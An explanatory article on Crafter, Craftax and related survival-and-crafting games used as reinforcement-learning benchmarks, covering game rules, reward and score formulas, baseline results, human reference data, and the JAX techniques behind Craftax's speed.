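# Open-ended survival and crafting environments as benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents

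## What are survival and crafting environments, and why train agents in them?

Survival and crafting environments are small computer games in which researchers train and test artificial agents. The player has to stay alive on a randomly generated map while turning raw materials into better and better tools. The best known is Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of the video game Minecraft. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it for research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial, error and reward.

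A minute of Crafter might begin with the player standing on grass near a tree, seeing the map from above for four cells to the left and right and three up and down. The player walks up to the tree and presses the interact key several times to collect wood. With enough wood, the player can make a table, then use a little more wood beside it to make a pickaxe. The pickaxe can dig stone out of a mountainside, and at a table the player can combine wood and stone into a stone pickaxe, which is needed to mine iron. By now the player's food and water levels have dropped. There is a cow to eat a few cells away, but there is also a zombie nearby, and the lake is somewhere off the screen. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), who introduced Crafter's larger successor in *Craftax*, report playing at about five actions a second, so a minute of play involves about 300 decisions.

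Someone who knows Minecraft will guess most of these rules at once, but a learning agent starts without knowing them. It receives a picture, chooses one of 17 actions, and then receives the next picture and, rarely, a reward.

The other games in the family vary the same elements. The player sees only part of a map, which is usually a grid with raw materials scattered over it. Tools have prerequisites that form a technology tree, with wood needed before stone, stone before iron, and iron before diamond. The player needs food, water and sleep, and some creatures attack. Not every game has all of these elements; NetHack, an important ancestor, has plenty of monsters and hunger but little crafting.

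Hafner argues for such a game largely because it reduces the number of training runs needed. Most benchmarks test one narrow ability per environment, so a researcher who wants a broad picture has to train agents many times. In Crafter, a single training run involves exploration (the agent isn't told that tables exist), memory (of where a lake was, for example), planning through the technology tree, and coping with an unfamiliar map. Hafner also points to the pressure to survive, since an agent that does nothing in Crafter starves, while in many earlier environments it could last indefinitely. The game's state is simple enough for an experimenter to edit, too. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, chose the game partly because they could add a diamond or remove a pickaxe, leave everything else alone, and see how a trained network's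 output changed.

### The vocabulary, with examples from the game

An episode is one life of the player. In Crafter, it ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps, where a step is one action by the agent and one update of the game. Most episodes end well before the limit. The well-trained agent that Naderi and colleagues studied had a median episode length of 632 steps over 10,000 episodes.

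The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes the current view as input and outputs a probability for each action. When the agent is in front of a tree, for example, "interact" might get 90% and "sleep" close to 0%.

Reward is the number the agent receives after a step. In Crafter, the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. Each health point lost subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and each one regained adds 0.1. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. For example, an agent that collects wood, drinks and places a table before a skeleton kills it ends with a return of 2.1. It gets 3 for the achievements, minus 0.9 for the nine health points between full health and death.

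Learning algorithms normally discount rewards, which means they count a reward for less the later it comes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steep the discounting is. With γ = 0.99, the value Naderi and colleagues use, a diamond collected on the tenth step from now counts for about 0.91 of its full value, and one collected on the three-hundredth counts for about 0.05.

A value function gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a situation onward if it keeps to its policy. In symbols, the definition that Naderi and colleagues use comes to

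$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

where *s* is the situation, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards on the steps that follow it, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen while the agent keeps to its policy. A diamond in view should raise the value a good deal if the player already holds an iron pickaxe, and much less if the player has only a wooden one. Nobody can compute this average exactly for Crafter, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate it.

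The critic matters because the policy learns from its predictions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in this literature, runs the current policy for a while and then compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. If hitting the tree turned out better than predicted, the policy becomes more likely to hit trees, and if it turned out worse, less likely. PPO clips each update to remove the incentive to change the policy a lot because of one lucky batch.

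PPO is a model-free method, so its training doesn't require predicting what the map will look like next. A model-based method learns such a predictor, called a world model, and uses it to try out actions before or instead of taking them in the real game. The world model might learn, for instance, that interacting with a tree adds one wood to the inventory. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the modern form of this idea to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which joined real experience, model learning and planning in one loop. Naderi and colleagues set out to determine whether a model-free network also ends up with something like a world model as a by-product of estimating value.

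Partial observability means that the agent cannot see everything that matters. Crafter's map has 64 by 64 cells, and the agent sees a 9 by 7 area at a time, about 1.5% of the map. An agent that acts only on its current view cannot find its way back to a lake it passed a hundred steps ago. A competent agent therefore needs an internal record of what is probably outside its view, which researchers call a belief.

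When rewards are sparse, most steps don't show whether the agent is doing well. Crafter offers at most 22 full rewards in an episode of hundreds or thousands of steps, and some arrive long after the action that earned them. For example, a sapling can take many hundreds of steps to become edible. Agents also rarely reach the later rewards by chance. In Hafner's test, a player that chose actions at random for a million steps placed a table in 4.4% of its episodes and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%, and its rate for collecting stone rounded to zero.

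Procedural generation means an algorithm builds a new map for every episode. The forest that lay north of the starting point last time may now be a mountain, so a memorised route is useless. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) trained agents on limited sets of NetHack dungeons and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on few dungeons did well on those but badly on the new ones, and the gap was narrow only with 1,000 or more training dungeons.

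### From Atari to Craftax

The dominant benchmark of the 2010s, a collection of more than fifty Atari 2600 games, showed why random maps are needed. Each game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same outcome, so an agent can score well by replaying a memorized sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally changes a move at random. An earlier comparison had found it ahead of the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a standard learning agent. Machado and colleagues then introduced a 25% chance at each step that the console would repeat the previous action instead of taking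 the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, and DQN's only to 3,123.

Minecraft seemed promising because every world is new and the player can dig it up and rebuild it. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) opened the game to AI researchers, but much of the work that followed used simplified versions, with small closed maps or two-dimensional movement. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) used the full game. Agents started with nothing and had fifteen minutes of game time to obtain a diamond, with small rewards for the items needed on the way. Because an agent acting at random would practically never find a diamond, the organizers supplied over 60 million recorded moments of human play to learn from. Even so, no team obtained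 a diamond, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020). Dreamer, an agent with a learned world model, later did so without human recordings. For everyday research, the bigger problem was that Minecraft is slow. Hafner adds that it needs Java and a window server, and that there was no agreed way to score agents in it.

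Crafting can be studied without Minecraft's graphics. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, reduced it to a flat grid with raw materials and workbenches. In one task the agent must fetch a gold nugget from across the water, so it has to collect wood and iron, combine them into a bridge at a workbench and lay the bridge. The only reward comes at the end. When a task has four or five such stages, an agent that starts by acting at random essentially never reaches the reward. They therefore gave the agent a list of stage names, such as "get wood", without explaining what the names meant. Agents that learned one reusable sub-policy per name completed 89% of tasks, while the alternatives completed between 44% and 49%. This environment has a technology tree but no hunger or dangerous creatures.

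NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that Küttler and colleagues turned into a training environment without changing its rules. The player descends through more than fifty randomly generated levels to fetch an amulet and then has to get out again. Because NetHack draws its world as text symbols, it runs far faster than Minecraft. It has over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, and a player who doesn't know how they work can easily die. One level holds Medusa, whose gaze kills. A player can survive by tying a towel over the hero's eyes, or kill her by holding up a mirror, but first has to cross water that rusts armour, blanks scrolls and may hide a kraken. Greasing the armour stops the kraken from getting a grip, but if the can of grease is cursed, the grease ends up on the hero's hands and the weapon slips out.

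People take years to learn NetHack, usually with a wiki open. After a billion steps of training, the basic agent of Küttler and colleagues averaged 748 points with its best character, while human winners' scores start in the low hundreds of thousands. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), a paper on recorded NetHack play, reports that episodes are ten to a hundred times as long as those in the strategy game StarCraft II. Hafner objects that so much of the difficulty comes from facts specific to NetHack. For example, learning what a cursed can of grease does would not obviously make an agent better at anything else.

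It is hard to tell whether a new method improves memory by testing it in a game where agents die for many unrelated reasons. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets researchers build small levels out of NetHack's parts. In one example, the player must find a wand of death in a labyrinth, use it on a minotaur and eat the apple at the centre. Existing methods could already solve every task in Minigrid, an earlier set of simple rooms with keys and doors. Procgen, sixteen arcade-style games with random levels, prevents agents from memorising levels, but Küttler and colleagues judged that it has too few kinds of object and interaction to last as a benchmark.

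Crafter was designed to sit between these. It takes tools, hunger and night-time monsters from Minecraft and a new map for each episode from Procgen and NetHack, but its rules fit on a page. Hafner's baseline agents finished training in under a day on one graphics processor. The stated aim was to make faster progress towards Minecraft, not to replace it. By 2024, however, Matthews and colleagues considered Crafter, NetHack and Minecraft too slow for a laboratory without large computing resources, and Minigrid and Procgen too simple to be a challenge. They rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster, and then built Craftax on top of it, with nine floors and many mechanics borrowed from NetHack.

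### What "open-ended" means here

Hafner describes Crafter as an open-world game, meaning that players can roam the map as they like. "Open-ended" is a broader term. *Project Malmo*, a 2016 demonstration, already listed Minecraft's "open ended nature" among its attractions. Matthews and colleagues use the term in the subtitle of their Craftax paper, and by it they mean worlds generated by an algorithm, skills that an agent acquires and reuses, long-term dependencies, and continual learning. The project's web page, *The Craftax Benchmark* by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, mentions only "a diverse range of different skills and tasks to perform".

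Matthews and colleagues also had a practical reason for using the word "open-ended". Crafter's evaluation rules allow one million steps of training, so it mainly tests how quickly an agent learns. They wanted to study what appears when learning goes on for much longer, and they argue that open-ended research should not have a fixed limit on experience. Since some limit is unavoidable, they set theirs at a billion steps, which is over six years of continuous play at human speed.

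They cite Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) for the term itself, but the standard in that essay, *Open-endedness*, is much more demanding. Its model is biological evolution, which has kept producing new kinds of thing for billions of years. Computer programs that imitate evolution do not come close, even those that select only for novelty and ignore performance. In a maze, such a program finds interesting routes for a while, but eventually it has been everywhere it can go. Stanley and colleagues argue that these programs lack a process that produces new problems along with new solutions. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of staying alive, and their existence made giraffes possible. Stanley and colleagues call the commercial games *Spore* and *No Man's Sky* impressive, but think such worlds could be far grander if they rested on more than "clever hand-coded parameter spaces".

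Crafter seems unlikely to pass this test. Its designer specified 22 achievements, and Craftax has 65. A new map rearranges the same materials, and an agent cannot create new kinds of material, tool or goal. A person can also complete Craftax's whole list, as one of its designers, who knew the rules, did in a single run after about five hours of play.

There are two reasonable arguments for using these environments to study open-endedness. First, Stanley and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and expect partial cases to be useful, and Crafter does allow behaviour that nobody listed. When Hafner trained an agent for 50 million steps, it dug tunnels, and at night it sealed itself into caves with stones to keep the zombies out. Second, the training method can generate new problems as the agent improves, which Stanley and colleagues say is missing. In unsupervised environment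 design, a second algorithm picks or edits maps to match what the agent can currently almost do, and Matthews and colleagues built Craftax so that such algorithms can reach every part of the game's state. However, the editing methods they tested either swap existing tiles or vary the noise that shapes the terrain, so the problems still come from the same hand-coded space.

The replies justify using these games to study open-ended learning better than they justify calling the games open-ended. The games have not so far been open-ended in the strict sense, because their novelty has come from the designers. Hafner expected in 2021 that someone would have to add new enemies, resources and achievements as agents improved, and Matthews and colleagues added them three years later.

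## How does Crafter work, and how is an agent scored?

Hafner (2021) explains Crafter's rules in words, and the code published with the paper, about a thousand lines of Python, adds quantities such as how much wood a table requires and how quickly the player gets thirsty. These quantities explain much of where agents fail. The description below is of version 1.8.3, the stable release.

### The world and its dangers

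At the start of each episode, the program fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells with terrain. It uses noise functions, which give each cell a random number close to those of its neighbours, so that high values clump together. The program puts rock where the noise for mountains is high, then cuts caves and tunnels into it. It puts lakes, often with a sandy shore, where the noise for water is high. The rest becomes grassland with patches of forest. The program lowers both values near the centre so that the player always starts on grass.

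Coal is found in certain zones of the rock, where it fills about 15% of the cells. Iron zones are smaller, but iron fills about 25% of their cells. Diamonds have no zones of their own. Each rock cell far enough inside a mountain has a 0.6% chance of being a diamond, so even a map made entirely of rock would have only about 25, and some maps may have none.

The agent receives its 9 by 7 view as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Below the map, two rows of icons with digits show the player's condition and supplies, which the agent has to learn to read. It has 17 actions. Four move the player, one does nothing and one starts sleep. A single "interact" action collects, drinks, eats or hits whatever is in front of the player. Four actions place a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling, and six make a pickaxe or a sword from wood, stone or iron. If the player lacks the materials for an action,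 it has no effect but still uses up a step.

Health, food, water and rest all start at their maximum of 9. While awake, the player loses one point of food every 26 steps, one of water every 21 and one of rest every 31. While all three are above zero, the player recovers one point of health every 26 steps. Once any of them reaches zero, the player instead loses one point of health every 16 steps. A player who stands still and meets no monsters therefore dies of thirst at around step 340. One drink restores one point of water, and eating a cow restores six points of food. Sleep restores rest, halves the rate of hunger and thirst, and doubles the speed of healing, but the player can't do anything else until rest is full again or something attacks.

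A day lasts 300 steps and is darkest at step 210. For about 125 steps of each day, the light is below half strength, and the program covers the dimmed picture with noise, most heavily towards the edges. More zombies also appear on the grass at night. In a large patch of grassland, 12 cells by 12, the program adds zombies until there are three in the middle of the night, but stops at one or none by day. A zombie within eight cells usually moves towards the player. Its blow removes two health points, or seven if the player is asleep. Killing a zombie takes five bare-handed hits or one hit with an iron sword.

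Skeletons live in the tunnels and shoot arrows, which also do two points of damage. An arrow that hits a table or furnace destroys it. Cows wander at random and are harmless. Lava fills some areas deep inside the mountains, and stepping on it kills the player instantly. The longest of the 100 human games that Hafner recorded lasted 3,143 of the allowed 10,000 steps.

### The road to a diamond

The longest chain in the technology tree has ten achievements and ends with collecting a diamond. It requires five pieces of wood, five stones, one piece of coal and one piece of iron. The player first collects wood and uses two pieces to build a table. With the table in one of the eight surrounding cells, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from a third piece and uses it to mine stone and coal. Next to a table again, the player makes a stone pickaxe from one piece of wood and one stone, and uses it to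 mine iron. The other four stones make a furnace. With both a table and a furnace in the surrounding cells, the player combines the last piece of wood, the coal and the iron into an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine a diamond.

Tools don't wear out, so getting a diamond requires five wood, five stone, one coal and one iron. Collecting, placing and making everything, then mining the diamond, takes 18 actions. The player spends the remaining steps walking, searching and staying alive. The shortest human game in which the player collected a diamond lasted 318 steps, or about a minute of play.

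Much of the difficulty comes from distance. Trees grow on grassland, stone lies in the mountains, and the table stays where the player put it. To make a stone pickaxe, the player must either carry stone back to the table or bring enough wood to the mountains to build another one.

Eating a plant requires no tools, but it is the rarest achievement among human players. Interacting with grass yields a sapling one time in ten. The player then has to plant it on grass, where zombies also appear, and wait more than 300 steps for it to ripen. That is longer than a full day, so the plant has to survive a night. It grows only while the player is fewer than 18 steps' walk away. A zombie, a skeleton or even a cow destroys the plant if it stands next to it for a single step. Players can protect the plant by walling it in with stones, so they usually have to mine before they can farm. An agent that has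 never eaten a plant has no indication that protecting the sapling and waiting will lead to another reward, because planting it earns a reward immediately and the plant then provides nothing for more than 300 steps.

### Reward and score

On top of the 1 for each newly unlocked achievement, the reward rises or falls by 0.1 with every health point. Over a whole episode these health terms cancel, except for the difference between starting and final health. If *U* is the number of achievements unlocked and *h* the final health, the return is

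$$R = U + \frac{h - 9}{10}$$

An episode that ends in death therefore returns *U* − 0.9, with no further penalty for dying. The health term hardly affects the final total, though it can still affect what an agent learns to pursue from moment to moment.

The image doesn't show which achievements the agent has already unlocked. Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* that the agent has to infer this from the rewards it has received. For example, drinking from the same lake gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second, and a network that receives only the current image cannot always tell the two situations apart.

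Hafner didn't want to rank agents by return, because an agent can raise its return a good deal by becoming more reliable at easy things. The Crafter score is instead a geometric mean of the success rates:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{\ln(1+s_1) + \ln(1+s_2) + \cdots + \ln(1+s_N)}{N}\right) - 1$$

Here *N* is 22 and *s*ᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement *i* at least once. A geometric mean multiplies *N* numbers and takes the *N*th root of the product, so a single zero would make the result zero. To avoid this, the formula adds 1 to each rate before taking the mean and subtracts 1 afterward.

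Suppose an agent unlocks eleven achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other eleven. Each of the first eleven contributes ln 101, or about 4.62, and each of the others contributes ln 1, which is zero. The average is 2.31, so the score is e^2.31 − 1, or about 9%. An agent that unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half of its episodes also averages eleven per episode and gets about the same return, but its score is 50%.

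How much the score gains from a small improvement in one success rate depends on how high that rate already is:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1+S}{N(1+s_i)}$$

For an agent with a score of 10%, raising the success rate for collecting a diamond from 0% to 1% adds 0.35 points to the score, while raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% adds 0.03. The wood improvement adds more to the return, at 0.05 per episode compared with 0.01 for the diamond. Raising any achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% increases the score exactly as much as raising another's from 49.5% to 100%.

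A 1% success rate for diamonds is unlikely to be luck. If episodes last 300 steps on average, a million steps contain over 3,000 of them, so the agent must have collected a diamond in more than 30. A single lucky diamond would add less than 0.02 points to the same agent's score.

Another reason Hafner gives for the geometric mean is that it suits agents that train without the game's reward, which may try something a few times and then move on. The drawback is that agents that do train on the reward are scored on a different quantity from the one they learn to maximize. A small network might earn the most reward by perfecting the easy tasks and ignoring the hard ones, which would lower its score.

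### The first results

Hafner trained three well-known algorithms ten times each under the million-step limit. DreamerV2 learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. PPO, described earlier, is model-free. Rainbow, also model-free, estimates the value of each possible action and combines several refinements of that idea. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent, a random player and the human experts unlocked each achievement. It also lists each achievement's requirements, taken from the code.

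| Achievement | Requirement | Random | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Humans |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Collect wood | tree | 24.4 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place table | 2 wood | 4.4 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make wood pickaxe | table; 1 wood | 0.3 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Make wood sword | table; 1 wood | 0.3 | 9.8 | 20.1 | 40.2 | 45 |
| Collect stone | wood pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 42.7 | 100 |
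| Place stone | 1 stone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 90 |
| Collect coal | wood pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 86 |
| Make stone pickaxe | table; 1 wood, 1 stone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Make stone sword | table; 1 wood, 1 stone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 78 |
| Place furnace | 4 stone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Collect iron | stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Make iron pickaxe | table, furnace; 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26 |
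| Make iron sword | table, furnace; 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22 |
| Collect diamond | iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Collect drink | water | 9.3 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Eat cow | cow | 0.4 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 89 |
| Collect sapling | grass (10% chance) | 50.2 | 97.4 | 66.7 | 86.6 | 67 |
| Place plant | sapling, on grass | 44.6 | 94.2 | 65.0 | 84.4 | 24 |
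| Eat plant | ripe plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Defeat zombie | zombie | 0.1 | 39.6 | 2.0 | 53.1 | 84 |
| Defeat skeleton | skeleton | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 31 |
| Wake up | sleep until rest is full | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 73 |
| **Score (%)** | | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| **Return** | | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

DreamerV2 was clearly the best of the agents. It collected stone in 43% of its episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%, probably because it didn't return to a crafting table with wood still in hand. An agent needs that pickaxe to collect iron, and DreamerV2's success rate was zero on every achievement beyond iron.

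A random player reliably earns the achievement for waking up, because it can fall asleep as soon as rest drops to 8 and its rest is full again a dozen or so steps later.

Two other agents trained without the game's reward. RND looks for images it predicts poorly, and Plan2Explore uses a world model to look for situations it could learn something new from. They scored 2.0% and 2.1%, barely above random play.

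These results are now mostly of historical interest. PPO's 4.6% reflects its settings, which came from Atari, more than the algorithm itself. Moon and colleagues later got 15.6% from PPO in the same million steps, with a larger network and some normalisation.

### The human games

Hafner recorded 100 games by five people as the human reference. They played with a keyboard after reading the instructions and practising for several hours. Players unlocked all 22 achievements in five of the 100 games, the quickest in 1,655 steps. To get a score comparable with the agents' ten runs, Hafner split the games at random into five groups, computed a score for each group and averaged the scores.

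The human players' score of 50.5% understates what a person can do in Crafter. The players made a wooden pickaxe in every game but made a wooden sword, which takes another piece of wood, in only 45%. They picked up saplings in 67 games and planted one in 24, while the random player planted one in nearly half of its episodes. They seem to have played to survive and get better equipment rather than to complete the list of achievements. Making the wooden sword in every game would by itself have added about two points to their score.

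The published human return of 14.3 doesn't match the results in the repository, where all 100 games average 13.0. The success rates in the table agree with the lower figure, since they add up to 13.9 achievements per game, or 13.0 after subtracting 0.9 for a death.

The 14.3 seems to come from the script in Hafner's repository that prints the returns. The paper describes the return as an average over the last 100,000 steps of training, but the script uses only one episode per run, the first to finish in that stretch. Each group of human games lasted less than 16,000 steps in total, so for humans the script uses the first game of each group. Those five games returned 12.1, 13.1, 12.1, 17.1 and 17.1. Their mean of 14.3 and standard deviation of 2.3 match the published numbers.

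Later researchers have used 14.3, or 65.0% of the maximum of 22, as the human level to beat, although the average over all 100 human games is 58.9%. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the 65.0% figure, but its best agent, at 67.4%, exceeds both.

### Which published numbers can be compared?

A percentage reported for Crafter can be a return or a score, and the two are easy to confuse. The improved PPO agent of Moon and colleagues has a return of 10.3, or 47% of the maximum, and a score of 15.6%. The measures can also rank agents differently: in the same comparison, DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, had a slightly higher return than PPO but a slightly lower score. The instructions on the official package page, PyPI's *Crafter*, are to report success rates and score instead of reward. Many papers still report the return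 first, so it is safest to look for both.

Scores are also more fragile than returns. When Dedieu and colleagues rebuilt the same PPO agent and ran it on Craftax-Classic, the return hardly changed, at 47.4%, but the score fell from 15.6% to 10.7%. They mark results from the original Crafter with an asterisk because the two games may not match exactly. It isn't clear whether the game or the rebuilt agent caused the drop, but a score depends heavily on the rates of rare achievements, which small differences can easily change. The margins of error aren't directly comparable either, because Moon and colleagues give standard deviations across ten runs, while Dedieu and colleagues give standard errors, which for ten runs are about a third as large.

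The metrics also cover different stretches of training. The official success rates count every episode from the first step to the millionth, including those in which the agent was still acting at random. An agent that unlocked nothing in the first half of its episodes and every achievement in each episode of the second half would have an official score of 50%, but would score 100% in a test at the end of training. A score from a finished agent on fresh maps therefore isn't comparable to an official one. The return is meant to describe only the last 100,000 steps. DreamerV2's success rates imply an average return of about 6.9 over the whole of training, well below the 9.0 in the table.

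Under the original rules, the agent sees only the image and may not use the numeric inventory, the player's coordinates or the map of cell types. Some later experiments use symbolic observations, which give the contents of each visible cell. The image contains almost the same information. When Dedieu and colleagues trained a network to translate Craftax-Classic images into symbols, it was right 99% of the time. But it needed 100,000 labelled examples, and an agent that learns from pixels has to acquire that skill from sparse rewards within its million steps.

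The training budget makes an even larger difference. Hafner set the limit at a million steps, about 56 hours of play at human speed, because a looser limit would turn the benchmark into a comparison of computing resources. Results from billion-step runs on the faster versions therefore need a separate comparison. A reported budget of a million steps can also leave out earlier training. In the comparison by Moon and colleagues, a planning agent based on MuZero with an added prediction task scored 4.4% from scratch and 16.4% when it first trained on 150 million steps of exploration data.

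Help from outside the game is the hardest case to classify. Hafner's scoreboard has a separate category for agents with external knowledge. This category includes the human players, whose advantage is listed as "life experience"; SPRING, a language-model agent that reads the Crafter paper; and Achievement Distillation, the main method of Moon and colleagues, which scored 21.8%. Dedieu and colleagues also excluded Achievement Distillation from their comparison because, they said, it uses external knowledge about the achievement hierarchy.

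Moon and colleagues train an agent without first giving it the number of achievements or the dependencies between them. Their method treats each step that brings an achievement reward as a milestone. Between rounds of ordinary PPO, it trains the network to represent each situation similarly to the next milestone in the same episode. It also matches milestones across pairs of episodes and trains the network to represent them similarly, so that collecting the first stone has a similar representation on different maps. The policy then receives the representation of the latest milestone as a kind of memory.

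The method's designers built into the training the facts that rewards in Crafter mark separate milestones, that each pays once per episode, and that the same milestones recur on every map. Nobody tells the agent that iron requires a stone pickaxe, so it would be unfair to say the agent was "told the technology tree". The scoreboard's label for the help, "reward structure", seems about right. In a game that paid a little for every step in the right direction, the method would have no obvious milestones to work with. The 21.8% is most usefully compared with the 15.6% that PPO reached without the extra training, because the budget was the same and the difference comes from the added method.

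## What does Craftax add, and why is it so fast?

A billion steps of Crafter would take about a week on a powerful desktop computer, even at the highest speed Matthews and colleagues could reach. In Craftax-Classic, their rewrite of the same game, an ordinary PPO agent trained on a billion steps in 51 minutes and came within about 10% of the maximum return. Because the rewrite meant Crafter was no longer much of a challenge, they also built Craftax, a far larger game that runs almost as fast.

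### Game and learning in one program

Conventionally, the game runs on the computer's main processor and the neural network runs on a graphics processor, or GPU. At each step, the main processor updates the game and sends the new observations to the GPU. The GPU computes the actions and sends them back, so both processors are idle much of the time.

Matthews and colleagues avoided this exchange by writing the game in JAX, a library that compiles Python code for GPUs and similar chips. Each game world is a set of arrays of numbers, such as one for the terrain and one for the player's supplies. The programmer writes the rules for one world, and an operator called vmap applies them to thousands of worlds in parallel. Making the player hungrier in 4,096 worlds then takes one subtraction on an array of 4,096 numbers, the kind of work a GPU does best. The neural network and the PPO updates are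 also written in JAX, so the compiler can combine playing and learning into a single program, and the observations never have to leave the GPU.

The table gives the best speeds that Matthews and colleagues measured, along with the time a billion steps would take at each speed.

| Environment | Steps per second | Parallel worlds | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 4,096 | 41 minutes |
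| Craftax | 266,961 | 4,096 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 1,024 | 36 hours |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 64 | 49 hours |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 1,024 | 7 days |
| MineRL (Minecraft) | 133 | 8 | 87 days |

Every test ran on one machine with an RTX 4090 GPU and a 24-core processor. For each game, the number of worlds started at one and doubled until memory ran out. The speeds cover the whole learning process, so they are lower than the speed of the game alone but closer to the speed seen in practice. The researchers couldn't get a learning algorithm to work with MineRL, so they measured it with random actions. Its speed with learning included would be lower.

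Craftax is fast because it runs many worlds at once. With 4,096 worlds, its total of 405,618 steps per second is only about 99 steps per second in each. Someone playing a single game gets no benefit at first. Matthews and colleagues warn on the package page that compiling can take around 30 seconds before the first frame and another 20 before the first action.

By these figures, Craftax-Classic is 257 times as fast as Crafter, and Craftax is 169 times as fast. The comparison isn't quite fair, because both Craftax versions were tested with symbolic observations, while Crafter has to draw an image at every step. Matthews and colleagues say their symbolic versions run about ten times as fast as their pixel versions, so with images on both sides, Craftax-Classic is probably closer to 25 times as fast as Crafter. They defend the symbolic version by arguing that exploration and memory are just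 as hard without images, and that learning to read pixels is a separate problem.

### What the speed costs

JAX needs the size of every array to be fixed when it compiles the program, so Craftax-Classic limits the world to three zombies, three cows, two skeletons and three arrows at a time. The program computes a move for all eleven slots at every step, then ignores the results for the empty ones. It also tracks at most ten growing plants.

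Choosing between alternatives also slows the program. An ordinary program builds a new world only if the player has died. Under vmap, every world must go through the same operations, so the program computes both alternatives in every world and then selects the right one. This wastes little computation for most rules, but building a new Craftax world means generating terrain and rooms for nine floors. Episodes usually last hundreds of steps, so the program would throw away over 99% of the worlds it built.

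Matthews and colleagues reduce this waste with "optimistic resets". At each step the program builds only a few new worlds and assigns them to the players whose episodes have just ended. In their example, 1,024 worlds run in parallel and the program builds 64 new ones per step. If episodes last 200 steps on average, about five of the 1,024 end at any given step. The number that end, *X*, follows a binomial distribution:

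$$X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}\left(1024, \tfrac{1}{200}\right), \qquad P(X > 64) < 10^{-10}$$

A run of a billion steps contains just under a million of these parallel steps, so the chance of running out of new worlds at any point in the run is below one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that episodes end independently, which is less true at the start of training, when every player begins at the same moment. If new worlds did run out, a few players would start in identical worlds, but this would do little harm because randomness in the game and in their actions would soon make their episodes differ. The method makes Craftax about twice as fast.

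### Is Craftax-Classic the same game as Crafter?

Matthews and colleagues tried to copy Crafter's rules as closely as they could in Craftax-Classic, and several of the differences look harmless. Craftax-Classic uses a slightly different noise function to generate terrain, and its images are 63×63 pixels instead of 64×64. It also caps the number of creatures, which Crafter does not, but the researchers say Crafter rarely has more creatures near the player than the cap allows.

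The differences in diamonds and plants are more important. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Craftax-Classic map contains at least one diamond, whereas a Crafter map may have none. It also reports that a sapling takes about 600 steps to ripen in Craftax-Classic, twice as long as in Crafter. An agent in Craftax-Classic can therefore always find a diamond in principle, but it has to survive much longer before it can eat a plant.

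Some past results also come from versions with bugs, which Matthews and colleagues list on the package page:

- Before version 1.5.0, the first sapling that a player planted could hardly ever ripen, if at all. This affected both games.
- Before version 1.6.0, walking into lava in Craftax-Classic didn't incur the usual penalty for lost health, and other deaths could incur too large a penalty.
- Before version 1.7.0, symbolic observations could show creatures that were really outside the view and, very rarely, leave out creatures inside it. In Craftax-Classic, the interact action could also bring dead creatures back to life.

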